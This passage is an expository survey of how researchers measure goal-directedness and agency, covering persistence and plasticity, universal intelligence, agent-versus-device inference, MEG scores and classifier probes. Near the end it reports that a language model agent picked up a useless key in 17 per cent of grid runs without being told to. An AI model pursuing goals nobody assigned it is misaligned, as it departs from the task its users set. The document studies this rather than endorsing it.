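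They also hid a heat source under a metal plate and asked a person to find it with one finger, moving along the lines of a grid. Over 40 runs, the person usually began to feel the heat about four squares from the source. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that range and mostly lower further out. Plasticity was only 0.18, because the person had to wander until they felt some heat.

The bacteria were therefore less persistent than the person but more plastic, which Lee and McShea take as evidence that persistence and plasticity are separate properties. They warn against reading the result as a comparison of species, since the two set-ups had so little in common. The bacteria's plasticity score may be too high, because it counts only bacteria that crossed the finishing line while the camera was following them. Long, winding paths are more likely to be missing, especially those that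 started far away, and this makes the slope too shallow. Lee and McShea doubt that this biases the result, but even bacteria swimming at random would look fairly plastic if only the quick ones counted. The person's plasticity score may be too low. A heat source three squares across and four up is five squares away in a straight line but seven steps away on the grid, so even a perfect searcher could score below 1.

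Detours cause a more serious problem. In the cup, B takes three steps towards the food and stops. All its moves are good, so its persistence is a perfect 1, unless its bumps against the wall count as moves. C reaches the food in 12 steps, but three of them lead away from it, so C scores lower. Plasticity can't correct the ranking, because B never arrives, so it has no path length to plot. Measuring distance along the shortest open route, as C's map does, would put C ahead. But the observer would need a map of every obstacle, and Lee and McShea already list the knowledge their method requires among its limitations.

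### Success in every computable environment

A score from one channel or one metal plate may not carry over to anywhere else. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went to the other extreme and added up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-\ell(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. The weight depends on ℓ(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. People usually write this as K, but it is unrelated to search efficiency. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

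One of their environments rewards a temporary sacrifice. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb, and after a climb it always slides down on the next step. At step k, resting earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, climbing earns nothing, and sliding earns 2⁻ᵏ. An agent that looks only at the next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead alternates between climbing and sliding and collects 1/3. In another environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one, which requires memory. Memory and foresight therefore both raise an agent's score. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess.

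Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. Showing that a 30-bit program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those may keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated programs, using a complexity measure that also accounts for running time.

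The weights are controversial too. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. If adding a cup-shaped wall to an open field takes 20 more bits, success in that cup counts about a millionth as much as success in the field. Such traps affect the score only because there are so many of them. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. A rule about which hypothesis to believe does not obviously determine how much success in a complicated environment should count.

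The length of a program also depends on the language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs it. Switching machines changes any length by at most the length of a translation program. But because length is an exponent in the formula, a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. They describe an environment in which one first move brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing forever. A reference machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999. Every agent that starts with the right move then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it would do elsewhere. All other environments keep a thousandth of their old weight, as if their programs had become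 ten bits longer. In the same way, any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine.

Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents on their measure. But a machine can only be called simple relative to another machine. Leike and Hutter later concluded that the measure's scores are entirely subjective.

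### A ball in a bowl and a table of moves

A ball that starts at the rim of a smooth bowl, 10 centimetres from the bottom, rolls straight down. This takes 100 steps of a millimetre each. A random walker between the rim and the bottom takes 10,000, as in the corridor, so the ball's K is 2, nearly as high as the amoeba's. With steps of a centimetre, K is 1. If gravity is one of the constraints, the random walker can't move uphill either, and K is 0. The definition of K doesn't specify whether the slope belongs to the ball's policy or to its surroundings.

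The ball scores a perfect 1 for both persistence and plasticity on Lee and McShea's measures if one stops counting when it first reaches the bottom. They avoid calling it perfectly goal-directed by applying the measures only to systems that people already agree have goals. The biologist Ernst Mayr, like Nagel, excludes the ball because of how it works. Mayr's reason is that no internal program guides it.

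To calculate universal intelligence for the ball, one first has to decide what counts as its observations and actions, for instance the slope under it and the direction it rolls. The ball follows one fixed rule regardless of reward, so it does well only where the reward happens to lie downhill, and its score is very low on any ordinary reference machine. This is the most sensible of the three results, and it comes from testing the ball in many environments instead of only in its bowl.

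Agent D, the table of moves, does better. In the cup, it makes the same moves as the planner, C, so it has the same K, persistence and plasticity. If the cost includes computation, D's K may be higher than C's, because looking up a move can take less work than finding a route.

A table that covers only the cup has almost no universal intelligence, but Leike and Hutter proved that a larger finite table can come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy. It only has to copy the policy's early moves, because later rewards count for less and less. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first ten steps account for 99.9 per cent of the total weight. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for those ten steps needs about 1.1 billion entries. A table for 100 steps would need about 10⁹⁹ entries, which is far too many to ever build.

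Legg and Hutter accept this result. They don't care how an agent works inside, and they point out that the same objection applies to any test of behaviour alone. They also leave computing resources out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They mention a proposal by David Dowe that would rule out tables by also requiring a compressed representation of the subject. For a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, C's map takes a million bits. D needs a move for every pair of position and goal, which takes two trillion bits at two bits a move. Counting bits would separate the two agents, but it requires looking inside them.

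## Measures based on how well a goal explains behaviour

An observer who can't look inside a system can still find out which description best predicts its behaviour. Dennett made this the test of agency. We can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics (Dennett's physical stance), an alarm clock from what its maker designed it to do (the design stance), and a chess player by assuming that she wants to win and knows the rules (the *intentional stance*). In his view, we should treat a system as an agent when the intentional stance helps us to predict it.

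*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a stone falls along a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat the room if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

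### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis states directly which action follows from what the system has sensed and done. An *agent* hypothesis states a goal, and one predicts the actions by working out what would best achieve it. If both classes of hypothesis start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{path}\mid\text{device})}$$

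They tried this on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's action could depend only on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent wanted one of the four balloons and knew the layout. Both could make occasional mistakes. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities the paper reports.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
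|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

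The odds that an agent produced the path are higher for the inefficient path than for the direct one, so they can't measure the degree of goal-directedness. They measure the strength of the evidence, and a long path can provide more evidence. The result for random movement means little, because both classes predict such movement worse than a hypothesis that gives every move a probability of one in four.

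The path that switches balloons has high odds of coming from an agent only if agents can change goals. When Orseau and colleagues required each agent to keep a single goal, the odds for the same path were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. The result therefore depends heavily on which agents and devices the observer includes.

The result also depends on how one counts computation. If the devices included every possible program, one of them would contain a planner and a goal, and would predict an agent's behaviour perfectly. Its only disadvantage would be the fixed length of the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time, but their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

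### A mouse with one choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a continuous score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), instead of a choice between two classes. Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it pursues that thing predicts its behaviour better than chance.

The hypothesis has to allow for agents that aren't very good at what they do. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves that level on average, so that the model assumes nothing else about the agent. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the real behaviour best:

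$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\ln \pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here U is a utility function, which gives a value to each outcome, π is the system's policy, and π′ is one of the model policies. At decision t, the system observes s and chooses action a from n options. The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms instead of base-two logarithms.

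Suppose a mouse has one choice, left or right, and can tell which side the cheese is on. If it goes to the cheese with probability p, the best model does the same, and the score is

$$\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.693 |
| 80% of the time | 0.193 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.193 |
| Never | 0.693 |

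If a mouse always finds the cheese, each run is twice as likely under the goal hypothesis as under a coin toss, so ten runs favour the goal hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. If the mouse finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, ten runs favour the goal hypothesis by only about 7 to 1 on average.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be negative for systems that do worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

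MEG has three other proven properties. Doubling the value of the cheese leaves the score unchanged, but would change it if the utility function were simply put into the standard formula from earlier work. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The score is also never negative, and its maximum is the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. Ten two-way choices therefore allow a score of up to 6.93, so MEG, like search efficiency, tends to rise with the length of the task. Dividing by the maximum would make tasks of different lengths easier to compare.

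### A cliff and a wider target

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff squares between them, and wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy except that some of its moves were random. With 10 per cent random moves the score was 2.4, with 50 per cent it was 0.20, and with 90 per cent it was almost zero.

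In the second experiment the policies were optimal, but the researchers made the task easier by letting more squares count as the goal. They also searched for the reward function that best explained each policy, as if they didn't know the goal.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best reward function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
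| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wide goal generally lowers the score because many policies reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy aims for it. The second score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts it better. In the first row, the search did worse than the actual reward, although in principle it should do at least as well. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

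The score drops surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10 per cent random moves. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones under the model, while random moves are as likely to go over the cliff as anywhere else. The search produced a reward function that fitted these policies much better, with a score of 26.1. MEG can therefore give a low score to an agent whose only fault is that its mistakes do not follow the pattern the model assumes.

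### When nobody knows the goal

A search for an unknown goal must restrict which goals count, because if the goal can be "to do exactly what the system did", every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over chosen variables, such as positions on the grid, that exclude the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

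They also proved that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later outcome. An agent that is goal-directed towards an outcome next week is therefore also goal-directed towards the state tomorrow through which it must act. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but a high score for the near state doesn't show whether the system cares about anything beyond it. A raven would score high for getting a bottle cap whether it planned to trade the cap or had merely come to value it.

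### Looking for goals in a network's activity

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define a policy's goal-directedness as how many times more likely the policy is under one method of generating policies than under another. One method is to pick a policy at random. Another is to pick a random reward function and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The reward function can be *dense*, with rewards almost everywhere, or *sparse*, with rewards in only a few places. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from two methods gives a policy a 90 per cent chance of coming from the more goal-directed method, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

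Xu and Rivera expect sparse rewards to produce more far-sighted policies because the reward is delayed. Rewarding every step towards the food would be enough to train the greedy agent B, but a system rewarded only when it reaches the food has to learn which early moves lead there.

In small random environments with ten states, the classifiers could distinguish optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in place. But the classifiers did poorly at distinguishing policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, the distinction that bears on far-sightedness. Tests in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive. When the researchers randomly replaced half of the actions that left a trained policy in place, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals.

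For language models, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (roughly, every word) of the text, and others from only one random token per passage. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could also tell the two kinds apart on a second set of problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens per passage between them.

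This is a real difference in the networks, but it may have little to do with goals. Predicting one random token doesn't require a model to give up anything now for a later reward. A copy trained on one token per passage also gets much less feedback, so the classifier may have detected how much the fine-tuning had changed the model. One could check this by training some copies densely but briefly. If the classifier also classified those as sparse, it would be measuring the amount of training.

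Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such classifiers can work in general, because two systems may pursue the same goal with different internal workings. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another network could not classify them by task from their raw weights. This result is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, which uses activity instead of weights and compares copies of a single model. The probes of Sokoban networks also found plans that affected the networks' moves. But these successes don't show that one classifier could find goals in many unrelated systems.

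### Any cheese, or this cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to all these scores is that they measure only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. Each description gives a different utility function, and the run alone gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

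Experiments can settle some of these questions. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) suggests that a goal determines which differences matter to an agent. If you only want to get to the park, all the routes there are equivalent, but if you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café form a separate group. To test whether a mouse cares about the kind of cheese, an experimenter can put cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and swap them at random. A mouse that always chooses the cheddar scores 0.693 for the goal of getting cheddar but zero for the goal of getting cheese, because it gets cheese whichever side it chooses.

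Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this process never ends, since there is always another untested difference. But an observer who wants to protect a larder needs to know whether the mouse will eat brie, not which brand it would prefer.

Some of their other cases are less of a problem. If there is no cheese in the maze, or the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does, random wandering is as good as any other strategy. They object that all behaviour is then equally goal-directed, but MEG gives all of it a score of zero, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence. A maze without cheese is a bad test of whether a mouse wants cheese. A stone is a difficult case because it can't move at all, but Rajcic and Søgaard grant that Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability could help there.

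Their case of two mice is harder to answer. If both are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Replacing one mouse with a robot that follows a known rule would make the problem manageable, but researchers would no longer be studying how two mice compete. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents. They still accept the scores as practical tools in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear.

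### Measuring within a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an observer must make four choices to decide whether something is an agent: where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls these choices a *reference frame*. If a person is holding a stick, for example, the observer can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. The choice of meaningful goals matters because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The paper argues from such cases and from earlier results, and leaves a formal proof for later work.

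McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for every system there is some combination of goals and beliefs, possibly a trivial one, that makes its behaviour optimal. The greedy agent B, which pushes forever at the back of the cup, is perfectly rational if it believes that the wall will give way at the next push. That such an interpretation exists is therefore no evidence of agency, and any useful test has to limit which goals and beliefs an observer may attribute to a system.

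Agency can depend on a frame and still be measurable, as speed is. But physics has formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such a formula for agency. Two systems scored in the same frame can be compared, while scores from different frames may be unrelated. Even within one frame, the result can depend on the choice of measure. For example, a row of numbers may backtrack on one measure of order but not on another.

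Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which is also too strong a word for many purposes. They themselves suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If we assume that C's goal is to reach food, we can predict where it will go when someone moves the food, whereas assuming that the rock has a goal adds nothing to what we can predict from physics. A ranking is more convincing if it holds in several reasonable frames. For instance, C outperforms B in the cup whether one counts steps, time or success.

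In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also say that agency is relative to a frame. A man whose sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk round his garden. They list eight dimensions of agency, including influence, coherence and speed of adaptation, and note that AlphaGo exceeds people in coherence but has far fewer options. A single score such as MEG doesn't separate these dimensions.

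### Memory, planning and delay

MEG doesn't directly measure the abilities that help a system get round obstacles. In the open field with food four squares to the right, only one move is optimal at each step if arriving sooner is better. A, B and C therefore all get the maximum score of 4 ln 4, or 5.55 nats, even though A can only go right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets.

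B's score changes in the cup. The square where B gets stuck is further from the food, measured along the open route, than any of its neighbours, so the unsigned version of MEG might give B a small positive score for avoiding the food. The optional sign would make B's score negative, which is more sensible. But no version can distinguish C from D, the agent with a table of moves, as long as they make the same moves.

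Memory can affect the score if the task requires it. Suppose a driver wants the second of two identical motorway exits. A driver who can count exits passes the first and takes the second, and scores 2 ln 2, or 1.39. A driver with no memory has to treat both exits alike and can do no better than toss a coin at each, which works a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues point out that limited memory can make a random policy the best one, but MEG always gives purely random choices a score of zero, so the driver with no memory scores zero despite doing as well as possible.

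Delay is harder to detect. An animal that always takes one grape now and an animal that always waits for two both score 0.693 on that choice, for any utility function that ranks one option above the other. The optional sign would distinguish them, but the observer would first have to decide how much the delay should reduce the value of the later grapes, and that decision would determine which animal gets the positive score.

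An experimenter can learn more from these measures by scoring the same system in several settings. If its score for reaching food, as a share of the maximum, stays high when the experimenter adds a wall, the system can deal with that wall. If the score falls, the system may have stopped pursuing the food, or it may not know where the wall is.

The probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* can help tell these apart. The language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids it could see in full. On average, 57.9 per cent of its wrong moves were optimal on the internal map the probes recovered. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The probes also misidentified about 30 per cent of squares, which could hide real matches or create false ones. When the researchers added a useless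 key to some grids, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, although the instructions gave it no reason to. A score based only on the stated goal would count any detour for the key as error, while a search for unknown goals might show that the model was also pursuing keys to a small degree.
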